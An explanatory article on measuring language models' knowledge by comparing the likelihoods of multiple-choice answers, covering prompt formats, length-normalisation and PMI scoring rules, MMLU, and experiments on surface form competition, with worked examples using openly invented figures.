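# Testing domain knowledge in language models by comparing the likelihoods of multiple-choice answers

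## How answer likelihoods are used to test what a language model knows

Answer-likelihood testing measures what a language model knows about a subject by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the answers of multiple-choice questions. A program gives the model a question, computes how probable each offered answer is as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model does not write an answer itself. The model's score is the share of questions on which this choice matches the answer key. Researchers use the method mainly on models that have not been trained to converse or follow instructions, and many treat the score as a measure of the knowledge stored in the model.

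### From probabilities to an answer

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given any text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Much of the training text states facts, so a capable base model puts most of its probability on "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is". Knowledge tests use these probabilities to assess what a model knows.

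Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier part of the answer already in place. Such products soon become tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens, the log-likelihood is:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

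The log-likelihood is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. Dividing it by m, the number of tokens in the answer, gives the per-token log-likelihood, which keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long.

The question "Which animal is a mammal?", used in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the procedure. Its four options are great white shark, bottlenose dolphin, rainbow trout and common octopus. The steps below follow *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used testing program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness of the research group EleutherAI.

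1. Write the prompt: "Question: Which animal is a mammal?" and, on a new line, "Answer:".
2. Attach the first option after "Answer:" and run the model once over the whole string. A single run returns the model's prediction at every position, so the program has no text to generate.
3. At each position inside the option, look up the probability that the model gave to the token standing there. The positions inside the question do not count.
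4. Take the logarithms, add them up and divide by the number of tokens in the option.
5. Do the same for the other options and choose the one with the highest result.
6. Compare the choice with the key. The model gets one point or none, and its accuracy is the average over all questions.

The figures in the following table are invented, as is the division into tokens, but they have the shape that real ones have.

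| Option | Probability of each token | Log-likelihood | Tokens | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great white shark | great 0.004, white 0.10, shark 0.80 | −8.05 | 3 | −2.68 |
| bottlenose dolphin | bott 0.0002, len 0.90, ose 0.99, dolphin 0.95 | −8.68 | 4 | −2.17 |
| rainbow trout | rainbow 0.001, tr 0.15, out 0.98 | −8.83 | 3 | −2.94 |
| common octopus | common 0.01, oct 0.002, opus 0.99 | −10.83 | 3 | −3.61 |

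The dolphin has the highest score after division, so the model's answer is counted as correct. Its opening, "bott", is the least probable of the four, but the rest of the name is nearly certain after it. Comparing the undivided totals would have selected the shark.

All four openings have very low probabilities, which is normal. After "Answer:" a model would give far more probability to words that are not among the options, such as "dog" or "whale". The test ignores these words and ranks only the listed strings.

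Small details of the text can change the likelihoods. Many models group a word with the space before it when they split text into tokens, so a space at the end of the prompt causes an unusual split. The EleutherAI program therefore moves that space to the front of each option.

### Three formats for the same question

In the example, the prompt contained only the question. Evaluators call this the cloze format, after the fill-in-the-gap exercises used in schools. Two other formats also include the answer options in the prompt.

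| Format | What the model reads | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question, then "Answer:" | The four full texts: "great white shark", "bottlenose dolphin" and so on |
| Hybrid | The question, the four options on separate lines without letters, then "Answer:" | The same four full texts |
| Lettered | The question, the four options marked A to D, then "Answer:" | The letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" |

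The lettered format looks most like a school exam and takes little compute. Each letter is a single token, so one run of the model gives all four probabilities, and answer length doesn't affect the comparison. However, the model must connect each letter with the text beside it before its knowledge of the subject can help. The cloze format doesn't require this skill, but it doesn't show the model the list of options. The model therefore can't compare them, and some questions and answers stop making sense, such as "Which of the following is true?" and "Both A and B."

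In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) call the lettered format "symbol scoring" and say that cloze scoring is hardly a true multiple-choice test, because the model is never shown all the options. Their hybrid prompt is the same as their lettered prompt, including the letters, and the same is true for Biderman and colleagues. Luo and colleagues test the hybrid with and without letters on 18 models, which lets them separate the effect of showing letters from the effect of scoring them.

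To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know exactly what text the model was given and which strings the program compared. Biderman and colleagues report that their own software tested one well-known question set in the hybrid format before version 0.4.0 and has used the lettered format since, so two scores from the same program on the same questions can come from different tests. Which format suits which model has to be found by experiment, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the lettered and cloze formats across 22 models and eight question sets.

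### What "zero-shot" means

Papers often describe these tests as zero-shot, a term with more than one meaning. Its current definition comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the work that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They distinguish settings by the number of demonstrations, meaning solved examples that stand in the prompt before the test question. A few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100 of them, a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Their zero-shot prompt does contain a task description, a sentence in ordinary language saying what the model should do. (Some earlier writers had used "zero-shot" for any test that leaves the model's weights alone, even with demonstrations in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues chose other terms to avoid the confusion.)

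The bare-question test also drops the description. Its prompt does not name the subject, and only the words "Question:" and "Answer:" hint that the text is from an examination. By contrast, a common prompt for examination questions opens with a line naming the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues include a condition that removes the subject from this prompt to see whether it matters.

Brown and colleagues concede that a test without demonstrations can be "unfairly hard", because even a person may not see what form of answer is expected. For example, the LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate that the sentence must end there, so a model spreads its probability over other sensible continuations. In their tests, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without demonstrations and 86.4% with demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank layout, which made it clear that the answer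 was one word.

Scoring likelihoods over a fixed list of answers removes part of this difficulty, because continuations of the wrong form are never candidates. The method can therefore work without a description.

### Why evaluators choose it

Evaluators compare answer likelihoods mainly because a base model may not answer a question when asked. It has learned to continue text, and a plausible continuation of an instruction may be another instruction or the next question in a quiz. Its written reply can be useless even when it has learned the fact. According to Biderman and colleagues, likelihood scores still give a usable ranking of small, weak or base models that cannot produce good text.

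*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,500 questions in graduate-level computational mathematics, adds practical reasons for comparing likelihoods instead of grading written answers. When a model writes its answer, a program has to find the answer in the text, and a rigid rule may miss a correct choice within a polite sentence. Written answers also depend on the settings used to sample tokens, so two runs may disagree. Likelihood scoring needs no parsing or sampling, and the same model with the same prompt gives the same score each time.

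Their claim that likelihood ranking also reduces the influence of the options' order and phrasing is less secure. Order cannot matter in the cloze format, because the prompt doesn't list the options, but it matters a good deal in the lettered format. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options on three subjects, using likelihood scoring throughout, 5 of the 11 models they tested changed rank. Scores are also repeatable only if the prompt stays exactly the same, including its spaces.

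### Where the method came from

In 2019 Radford, Wu and colleagues presented GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and tested it on many tasks without task-specific training. They speculated that a model good enough at predicting text would learn the tasks that the text contains. One of their tests, the Children's Book Test, gives ten candidate words for a gap in a story, and a language model can answer by comparing their probabilities. Also in 2019, the LAMA probes turned recorded facts, such as a person's place of birth, into sentences with a missing word and checked whether a model ranked the right word first. LAMA made explicit the idea of reading stored facts out of a language model, though the model chose from a whole vocabulary instead of a short list of options.

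Brown and colleagues then made likelihood comparison their standard method for multiple-choice tasks. For most tasks they compared per-token likelihoods, but for three sets of school-type questions they divided each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. Their appendix remained almost the only written description of the technique. Later groups added adjustments that became common without being properly documented, and Biderman and colleagues wrote a formal account partly to fix this gap. Their program has since become a shared reference point, and the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues and by Raimondi and colleagues both ran on it.

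### MMLU

The most common question set in this work is MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and other researchers released in September 2020. It has 15,908 questions, each with four options, so random guessing earns 25%. The questions cover 57 subjects, such as abstract algebra, international law, professional medicine and nutrition, grouped into humanities, social sciences, STEM and "other". Each subject has at least 100 questions, and evaluators normally test models on a subset of 14,042. In MMLU's original form, the answer options are labeled with letters.

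When MMLU was released, most models scored near 25%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 43.9%. By mid-2024 the strongest models scored about 88%, close to the 89.8% that its creators estimated for human experts. Developers of leading models have since largely moved to harder sets, but researchers still use MMLU for small models, which have more room to improve. Because its questions are divided by subject, it is also useful for testing knowledge of a single domain.

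Scores on single subjects can be misleading because some subjects have far more faulty questions than others. A 2024 manual review of 5,700 MMLU questions estimated that 6.5% of the whole set contained errors. In virology, the reviewers marked 57% of the questions as faulty, and a third had a wrong answer in the key. A low virology score may therefore reflect errors in the key more than gaps in the model's knowledge.

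### Who uses it in 2026

Likelihood tests are now used mostly on models early in their development and on models whose weights are public. During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and score them to see whether it is still improving. Researchers who try out new training methods on a small scale score their finished models the same way. Teams that remove a dangerous subject from the training data use these tests to check whether the model still learned it.

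Evaluators mostly test companies' chat models on their written answers instead. Computing a likelihood requires the model's token probabilities, and many commercial services release very few of these or none. Written answers are also closer to what customers receive. Raimondi and colleagues had to use both methods. They ranked likelihoods for five open-weight models and asked three commercial ones to write the number of the chosen option in a fixed layout, marking any other output as wrong. The best open model scored 89.4% and the best commercial model 90.9%, but the 1.5-point gap is hard to interpret because the procedures differed.

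### The claim that the score measures knowledge

Many papers claim more for likelihood scores than convenience. In *Regret Pre-training*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on 4 billion tokens of text, one with the standard training objective and two with a modified one, and compared them on zero-shot likelihood tests. They write that this procedure "assesses the intrinsic knowledge grounding of the model" without the variation from sampling and prompt design.

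Their MMLU results give that sentence little support. The ordinary model scored 24.5% and the modified ones 25.0% and 25.8%, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. They used the EleutherAI program's default settings, which for MMLU score the answer letters. A chance-level score in this format could mean that a model knows almost nothing, or that it has not learned to answer with letters. Biderman and colleagues describe a much larger model that did well on school science questions in the cloze format but no better than chance in the lettered one.

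Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) make a similar claim with a different set-up in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They gave instruction-tuned models five demonstrations and scored the answer letters on MMLU. They say this captures "the model's internal knowledge distribution", not its ability to follow an output format.

Hu and colleagues' own experiment makes the claim hard to accept as it stands. They put a persona before the questions, and average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest version, a few words such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a long one. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, dropped from 68.4% to 46.3% when each group of subjects had a persona chosen to match it. The weights were the same in both runs, so the model had not lost any knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona may shift the model towards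 following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. If they are right, the score depends on how much of its knowledge a model uses on a particular prompt, as well as on how much it has.

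## The scoring rules and what each one computes

A model's score depends on the prompt and on the rule that turns token probabilities into a choice. Evaluators use four such rules, and the same model can get a question right under one and wrong under another. All four start from the log-likelihood of an answer a given a question q. Three of them then normalise it, which means correcting it for the answer's length or for how common the answer is in general.

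Let L = log P(a | q) be the log-likelihood of answer a given question q, and let m and b be the number of tokens and characters in the answer. The PMI (pointwise mutual information) rule also uses the answer's prior, L₀ = log P(a), which is the log-likelihood of the same answer after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" with no question.

| Rule | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | L | How probable the whole answer is after the question |
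| Mean per token | L / m | How probable a typical token of the answer is |
| Mean per byte or character | L / b | How probable the answer is for its written length |
| PMI | L − L₀ | How much the question raises the answer's probability |

Leo Gao compared these rules in a 2021 note for EleutherAI that later work on testing methods still cites. The question "Where in the body is insulin made?" shows how they differ. In the next table, the character counts are real, but the token counts, log-likelihoods and priors are invented.

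| Option | Tokens | Characters | L | L₀ | L / m | L / b | L − L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 1 | 5 | −3.0 | −7 | −3.00 | −0.600 | 4.0 |
| Beta cells of the pancreas | 5 | 26 | −6.0 | −18 | −1.20 | −0.231 | 12.0 |
| The front lobe of the pituitary gland | 8 | 37 | −8.8 | −19 | −1.10 | −0.238 | 10.2 |
| *Highest score* | | | *Liver* | | *Pituitary* | *Beta cells* | *Beta cells* |

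Insulin comes from the beta cells of the pancreas, so the model gets the question right under the per-character mean and PMI, and wrong under the raw sum and the per-token mean, although its probabilities are the same under all four rules.

### The raw sum and short answers

The raw sum is the logarithm of the probability that text sampled from the model after the prompt would begin with the answer, as the EleutherAI note explains. Each additional token multiplies that probability by a number no greater than one, so a longer answer is at a disadvantage. For example, "Liver" has one token and "Beta cells of the pancreas" has five.

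The raw sum can never rank an answer above a shorter one that it begins with, whatever the model has learned. For example, if a question offers both "The pancreas" and "The pancreas and the liver", the longer answer can't score higher, because every reply that begins with it also begins with the shorter one.

The raw sum is still a sensible rule when the options have equal lengths, as in the lettered format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, uses it for two of its ten question sets. One is BoolQ, where the only answers, "yes" and "no", are one token each. The other is WinoGrande, where the program compares the likelihood of the same ending after two different sentences.

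### The per-token mean and long answers

Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens gives the mean log-probability. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's output, takes the exponential of this mean, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the insulin example, this is 0.05 for "Liver", 0.30 for the beta cells and 0.33 for the pituitary gland.

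Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can favor longer answers. An extra token raises the mean whenever its log-probability is higher than the mean so far. For example, if a one-token answer has a log-probability of −3.0, adding a token with a log-probability of −1.0 lowers the sum to −4.0 but raises the mean to −2.0. "Liver tissue" can therefore outscore "Liver" without being any more correct.

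Long answers tend to contain many tokens of this kind. The pituitary option might split into these tokens, again with invented numbers: "The" −1.6, "front" −4.1, "lobe" −1.1, "of" −0.1, "the" −0.1, "pit" −1.6, "uitary" −0.1, "gland" −0.1. After "pit", "uitary" is almost certain, and so is "gland" after that. Four of the eight tokens add up to only −0.4. Without them the mean would be −2.1 instead of −1.1, and the option would lose.

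Measurements on generated text also support this. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) averaged token log-probabilities by position across many texts and found that the average rose with position, by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20. This is indirect evidence for exam questions, because the models wrote those texts themselves and most exam options are shorter than 20 tokens.

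The per-token mean also depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A second model could give all three insulin answers the same log-likelihoods as the first but have a tokenizer that keeps "pituitary" whole. The pituitary option would then have seven tokens instead of eight, its mean would drop from −1.10 to −1.26, and the beta cells option would have the highest mean. The EleutherAI note makes the general objection that two models can agree on the probability of every string and still get different per-token scores. For this reason, EleutherAI's testing program does not report the per-token mean, even though it was the main rule for GPT-3.

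The same problem arose with single words in *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of methods for finding which training examples shaped a model's output. The tokenizer used there splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. The researchers chose the raw sum because length, rather than grammar, would have shifted a length-normalised comparison of the two words. They acknowledge that the raw sum has its own length bias, and they report results under both rules.

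### Dividing by bytes or characters

The number of characters in an answer is the same for every model, so dividing the sum by it removes the dependence on the tokenizer. Dividing by the number of bytes does the same. The two counts agree for plain English, but a Greek letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding, so "β cells" has seven characters and eight bytes. The EleutherAI program divides by bytes. It reports accuracy under the raw sum as "acc" and accuracy under the per-byte mean as "acc_norm", and many published results use these labels without explaining them.

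It is safer to say that dividing by characters reduces the length bias, although *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a guide to choosing test settings for base models, states that it removes the bias. A long word that the model can finish from its first few letters still adds many characters while barely lowering the answer's log-likelihood, and a difference of one letter can greatly lower a short answer's score.

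BoolQ shows the second problem. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.54 and "yes" 0.46. Gu and colleagues count the space before an answer as part of its length, so "no" is three characters long and "yes" is four. Dividing each log-probability by length gives −0.205 for "no" and −0.194 for "yes", so the program records "yes". They found that per-character scoring gave some models slightly better results on BoolQ than the raw sum, which they call an accidental side effect of the extra letter.

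Length correction can also be partial. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, uses the formula L / m^α. An exponent α of 0 gives the raw sum and 1 gives the per-token mean. In the insulin example, "Liver" scores highest when α is below 0.43, the correct answer (the beta cells) scores highest between 0.43 and 0.81, and the pituitary gland scores highest above that. Another question would have a different range that gives the correct answer, or none.

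The study tried α at 1.0 and 0.1, as well as PMI. These corrections raised accuracy on questions where the correct option was the shorter one and lowered it where the correct option was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. Whether the per-token or per-character mean works better also varies. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, the per-character mean was often better on two sets of common-sense questions, but models trained to write the answer's label often did better with the per-token mean.

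### PMI and Bayes' rule

PMI compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt. In the insulin example, the question makes "Liver" about 55 times as probable, the pituitary option about 27,000 times and the beta cells about 163,000 times. Predictable endings such as "uitary" add little to the score because they are just as predictable without the question.

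*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studies this rule as a remedy for different wordings of one answer splitting its probability. It also suggests why dividing by the number of tokens might work. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in a string roughly indicates how rare it is. On this account, the per-token mean is a crude version of PMI that divides instead of subtracting. The estimate is poor when tokens differ a lot in predictability. In the insulin example, the prior is −7.0 per token for "Liver" and −2.4 for the pituitary option, and the two rules disagree.

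PMI has a second reading, which follows from Bayes' rule in three steps.

1. The probability of a question and an answer occurring together can be split in two ways: P(a | q) × P(q) = P(q | a) × P(a).
2. Dividing both sides by P(a) × P(q) gives P(a | q) / P(a) = P(q | a) / P(q).
3. The logarithm of the left side is PMI. On the right side, P(q) is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the order.

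Ranking answers by PMI is therefore the same as ranking them by P(q | a), the probability of the question given the answer. The PMI of the beta cells is 1.8 higher than that of the pituitary gland, so the question is about six times as probable given the beta cells as given the pituitary gland.

For a real model this holds only roughly. Bayes' rule requires all four probabilities to come from one consistent distribution over pairs of questions and answers. There, P(a) would be the answer's average probability over every possible question. Nobody can compute that average, so evaluators use the answer's probability after a neutral prompt instead, and the result depends on which prompt they choose. If a different prompt gave the pituitary option a prior of −21 instead of −19, its PMI would rise to 12.2, the highest of the options.

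Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(a) "vary wildly". They explain that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not trained to judge fragments of documents without context, and that many exam answers are very rare on the web. They therefore keep the last words of the question template in the neutral prompt. For a question that ends in "because", they divide by the answer's probability after "because" alone.

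Holtzman and colleagues also tested how far a model departs from the exact identity, using COPA, a set of questions that ask for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They reversed its sentences so that each option came first and the model scored the same fixed sentence after it, which measures P(q | a) directly. If the model's probabilities followed Bayes' rule exactly, both versions would give the same answers. The largest GPT-3 model scored 89.2% with PMI on the original sentences and 83.6% on the reversed ones. Part of the gap may come from the rewriting, since "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites.

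A PMI value is also not a probability and should not be read as the model's confidence. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that turning P(a | q) / P(a) into a proper probability would require summing the same ratio over all possible strings. That sum would take far too much computation, and it would be unreliable because models estimate the probabilities of rare strings badly. PMI also requires running the model again to compute the priors, which the other three rules do not need.

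### GPT-3's choice of rules

Brown and colleagues used PMI instead of the per-token mean on only three question sets, ARC (school science), OpenBookQA (also science), and RACE (passages and questions from English exams in China). Their neutral prompt was "Answer: " or "A: ". The only reason they give for using PMI is that it brought "additional benefit" on the development set, the questions researchers keep separate from the final test for making such choices.

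The EleutherAI note criticises this choice because Brown and colleagues give no reason beyond better performance for using the rule on these tasks and not on others. Holtzman and colleagues add that Brown and colleagues reported PMI results for only three of more than 20 datasets and did not report per-token results for those three. Readers therefore cannot tell how many points the change of rule added.

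The rule was chosen on the development set, so the scores are not simply fitted to the test questions. A more serious objection is that a higher score does not make a rule a better measure of knowledge. The extra letter in "yes", for example, raises some models' scores on BoolQ but has nothing to do with what they know. Choosing a rule separately for each dataset also makes it hard to compare GPT-3 with a model that others tested under a single rule.

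The choice of scoring rule may shift a model's score by several points. Gu and colleagues collected the scores that different reports give for the same models on ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The reports on Meta's Llama 2 and on the OLMo models both used the cloze format without demonstrations, but the Llama 2 report used the per-character mean and the OLMo report used PMI. Falcon-7B scored 42.4% in the Llama 2 report and 47.5% in the OLMo report, and MPT-7B scored 42.6% and 46.5%. Other details of the prompts may also have differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

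Gu and colleagues tested all four rules on ten question sets with 15 base models, then chose one rule for each set. PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and the per-character mean was best for all 15 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and the per-character mean for seven. They chose the per-character mean for MMLU because it takes less compute, although this lowered scores by 0.4 percentage points compared with using the best rule for each model.

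They also chose rules mainly by which one gave the highest score. Unlike Brown and colleagues, they compared every rule on every set and published the results. They also explained that they used PMI on ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, because the answers there often contain unusual phrases that a model is unlikely to produce.

### Accuracy, share and plain probability

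A scoring rule determines which option counts as the model's choice. Evaluators then measure how well the model did, commonly with accuracy or one of two other measures. Let a* be the correct answer among k options.

- Plain probability is P(a* | q), the probability of the correct answer as a continuation of the prompt.
- Share among the options is P(a* | q) / [P(a₁ | q) + … + P(aₖ | q)], the correct answer's part of the probability that all the listed options receive together.
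- Accuracy is 1 if the correct answer has the highest score and 0 if it does not.

The score on a whole test is the average over its questions. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose training data from small experiments, defines all three scoring rules. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes them as steps in one calculation. The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, takes its exponential to get the probability, divides by the total probability of all the options to get the correct option's share, and then keeps only which option scored highest. The last two steps take the wrong options into account, and the last discards how much the highest-scoring option won by.

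The insulin question illustrates the effect across three hypothetical checkpoints of one model. The pituitary option stays at −8.8 at all three, and the option with the highest raw sum is the model's answer.

| Checkpoint | L, "Liver" | L, "Beta cells of the pancreas" | Plain probability | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −3.0 | −6.0 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 0 |
| Middle | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 27% | 0 |
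| Late | −1.8 | −3.0 | 5.0% | 23% | 0 |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the plain probability of the correct answer rises sevenfold and its share rises almost sixfold, but accuracy stays at 0 because "Liver" is still more probable. Accuracy wouldn't show the improvement under the per-character mean either, because it would be 1 at all three checkpoints.

Accuracy can also differ when the correct answer's probability is the same. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, the correct answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, each has 0.2 and the model is right. If it all falls on one wrong option, the model is wrong. When the model's answer is the option with the highest raw sum, a share above one half guarantees a correct choice and a share below one quarter rules it out. Between those limits, the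 result also depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options.

By the late checkpoint, the correct answer's plain probability has risen but its share has fallen. Both "Liver" and the correct answer have become more likely, and "Liver" has gained more in absolute terms. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as training compute grows, but for any given probability of the correct answer, the total on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a higher total over all the options may indicate that the training data covered the subject. Plain probability can therefore rise because a model has learned what answers in a field look like, before it can tell which is correct. The share corrects for this by comparing the options with each other.

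Plain probability and share also have the length problem. Without a correction, the plain probability of a long answer is tiny, and short answers dominate the average over a test. *LUMOS* avoids this by averaging the geometric mean over questions, which gives the beta cells 0.30 instead of 0.0025. Magnusson and colleagues offer per-token and per-character versions of all their measures and use the per-character ones by default. Their printed formulas divide the probability, rather than its logarithm, by the length. Taken literally, that would penalise long answers a second time, so anyone reproducing such a number should check the code as well as the formula.

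## Experiments that correct for competing wordings

PMI scoring became common because of the claim that likelihood comparison can pick wrong answers when different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. In the cloze format, a language model spreads a total probability of one over every possible string, not just the listed options. If the listed answer is "PC", the model may put most of its probability on "computer", which means the same thing but is not an option. That leaves little for "PC", so a wrong option can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface form competition, a surface form being one particular wording of an idea.

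The main example comes from CommonsenseQA. The question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the first option reads "U.S. of A." If such cases are common, raw likelihoods understate a model's knowledge, especially for answers with many synonyms.

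### Domain-conditional PMI

As a correction, Holtzman and colleagues proposed domain-conditional PMI, which uses a short phrase from the end of the prompt as the baseline so that the model still has a cue to what kind of text should follow. It works as follows for the question "Which machine runs a spreadsheet program?"

1. Write the question and end it with the domain phrase, here "the answer is:".
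2. Compute the probability of each option after this prompt.
3. Delete the question, keep "the answer is:", and compute the probability of each option again.
4. Divide the first probability by the second, or subtract their logarithms, and choose the option with the highest result.

The phrase depends on the task. For film reviews that the model must label as positive or negative, it is "The quote has a tone that is". With invented probabilities for two of the options, the calculation looks like this:

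| Option | After the question | After "the answer is:" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.06 | 0.001 | 60 |
| calculator | 0.20 | 0.005 | 40 |

The raw probability favors the calculator and the ratio favors the PC. Suppose that the model also gives "computer" 0.54 after the question, so the idea of a computer has 0.60 in total and the wording "PC" receives a tenth of it. If "PC" also receives a tenth of the idea's probability after the domain phrase alone, the tenth appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. In symbols, let G be the set of all wordings of answer a, s the share of G's probability that falls on a, and d the domain phrase:

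P(a | q) / P(a | d) = [s × P(G | q)] / [s × P(G | d)] = P(G | q) / P(G | d)

The rarity of the wording therefore cancels out if the share s is the same with and without the question. However, the ratio still contains P(G | d), which measures how common the idea itself is as an answer. If the baseline probability of "calculator" were 0.002 instead of 0.005, its ratio would be 100 and the model would get the question wrong, even though it gives the idea of a computer three times as much probability as the idea of a calculator. PMI corrects for both competing wordings and common ideas, and the second correction may be unwanted.

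### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and four sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 to 175 billion. They used 16 tests from 13 datasets, which included story endings, school exams, yes/no questions and text classification. The prompts in the main experiments contained no solved examples. The table gives the largest GPT-3's accuracy, in percent, on seven of the tests.

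| Test | Raw sum | Per-token mean | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| RACE, high school | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI came first or tied for first on 62.5% of the tests with this model and on 87% with the 2.7-billion model. No other rule won more than 25% of the tests at any model size. But PMI's gains varied widely. With the largest model, its median gain over the per-token mean was only about two points across the 16 tests, ranging from a loss of 24 points on HellaSwag to a gain of 33 on TREC, where the task is to identify what type of answer a question needs.

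The gains were also small compared with the variation between prompts. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on the film reviews, and PMI had the highest average for all eight models. For the largest model, PMI averaged 74.8% and the raw sum 72.5%, but the standard deviation between prompts was 14.0 points for PMI and 15.7 for the raw sum. With four demonstrations in the prompt, PMI still led in most cases, although the raw sum did better for two models on the film reviews.

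PMI did not consistently lead on three datasets, and a different rule was best on each. On HellaSwag, the per-token mean was best. GPT-2 wrote that dataset's wrong endings, which tend to fit the topic but read strangely, so an ending's own probability helps identify the right answer. PMI divides out that probability. On ARC Easy, the raw sum was best. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many of the correct answers there are stock phrases, such as the usual textbook sentence about how clouds form, so the commonness of an answer also helps. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.5% on HellaSwag and 36.2% on ARC Easy from the baseline probabilities alone, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. PMI's lower scores on these two datasets are therefore not clear evidence that it measures knowledge badly, because part of what it removes has nothing to do with the question.

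The third failure was BoolQ, where the baseline probabilities favor the same answer, yes or no, for every question. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, always giving that answer was 62.2% accurate, while PMI was 53.5% accurate. Holtzman and colleagues think the questions required more reasoning than these models could do.

They then used the reversed version of COPA to try to show that competition between wordings explained PMI's gains. Wordings can't compete there, because the model scores the same sentence after every option. In their example, GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The small change from "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered that option's log-likelihood from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the sentence about the bar closing scored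 about −12 after either time.

The example shows that wording can matter a great deal, but the COPA totals give weaker support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than PMI. Averaged over the eight models, the raw sum scored 71.9% on the original sentences and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI scored 74.8% on the originals. Reversing the sentences removes the competition entirely, yet it raised the raw score by less than a point, compared with almost three points for PMI. Unless the rewriting itself lowered the models' scores, most of PMI's gain on this test must come from something else.

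### A measure of the competition

A rise in accuracy after a correction does not show what the correction repaired. Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore set out to measure the competition itself in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. For each option ℓ they define G(ℓ) as the set of all its wordings, including ℓ. The competition on a prompt x is the probability that the other wordings take, added up over the options:

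competition = Σ [P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so this sum cannot be computed directly, but its upper limit is easy to compute. Let M be the total probability that the model gives to the listed options. All other strings, including the competing wordings, have a total probability of 1 − M, so the sum cannot exceed 1 − M.

This limit leads to a condition under which competition cannot have changed the model's choice:

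1 − M < P(top option | x) − P(second option | x)

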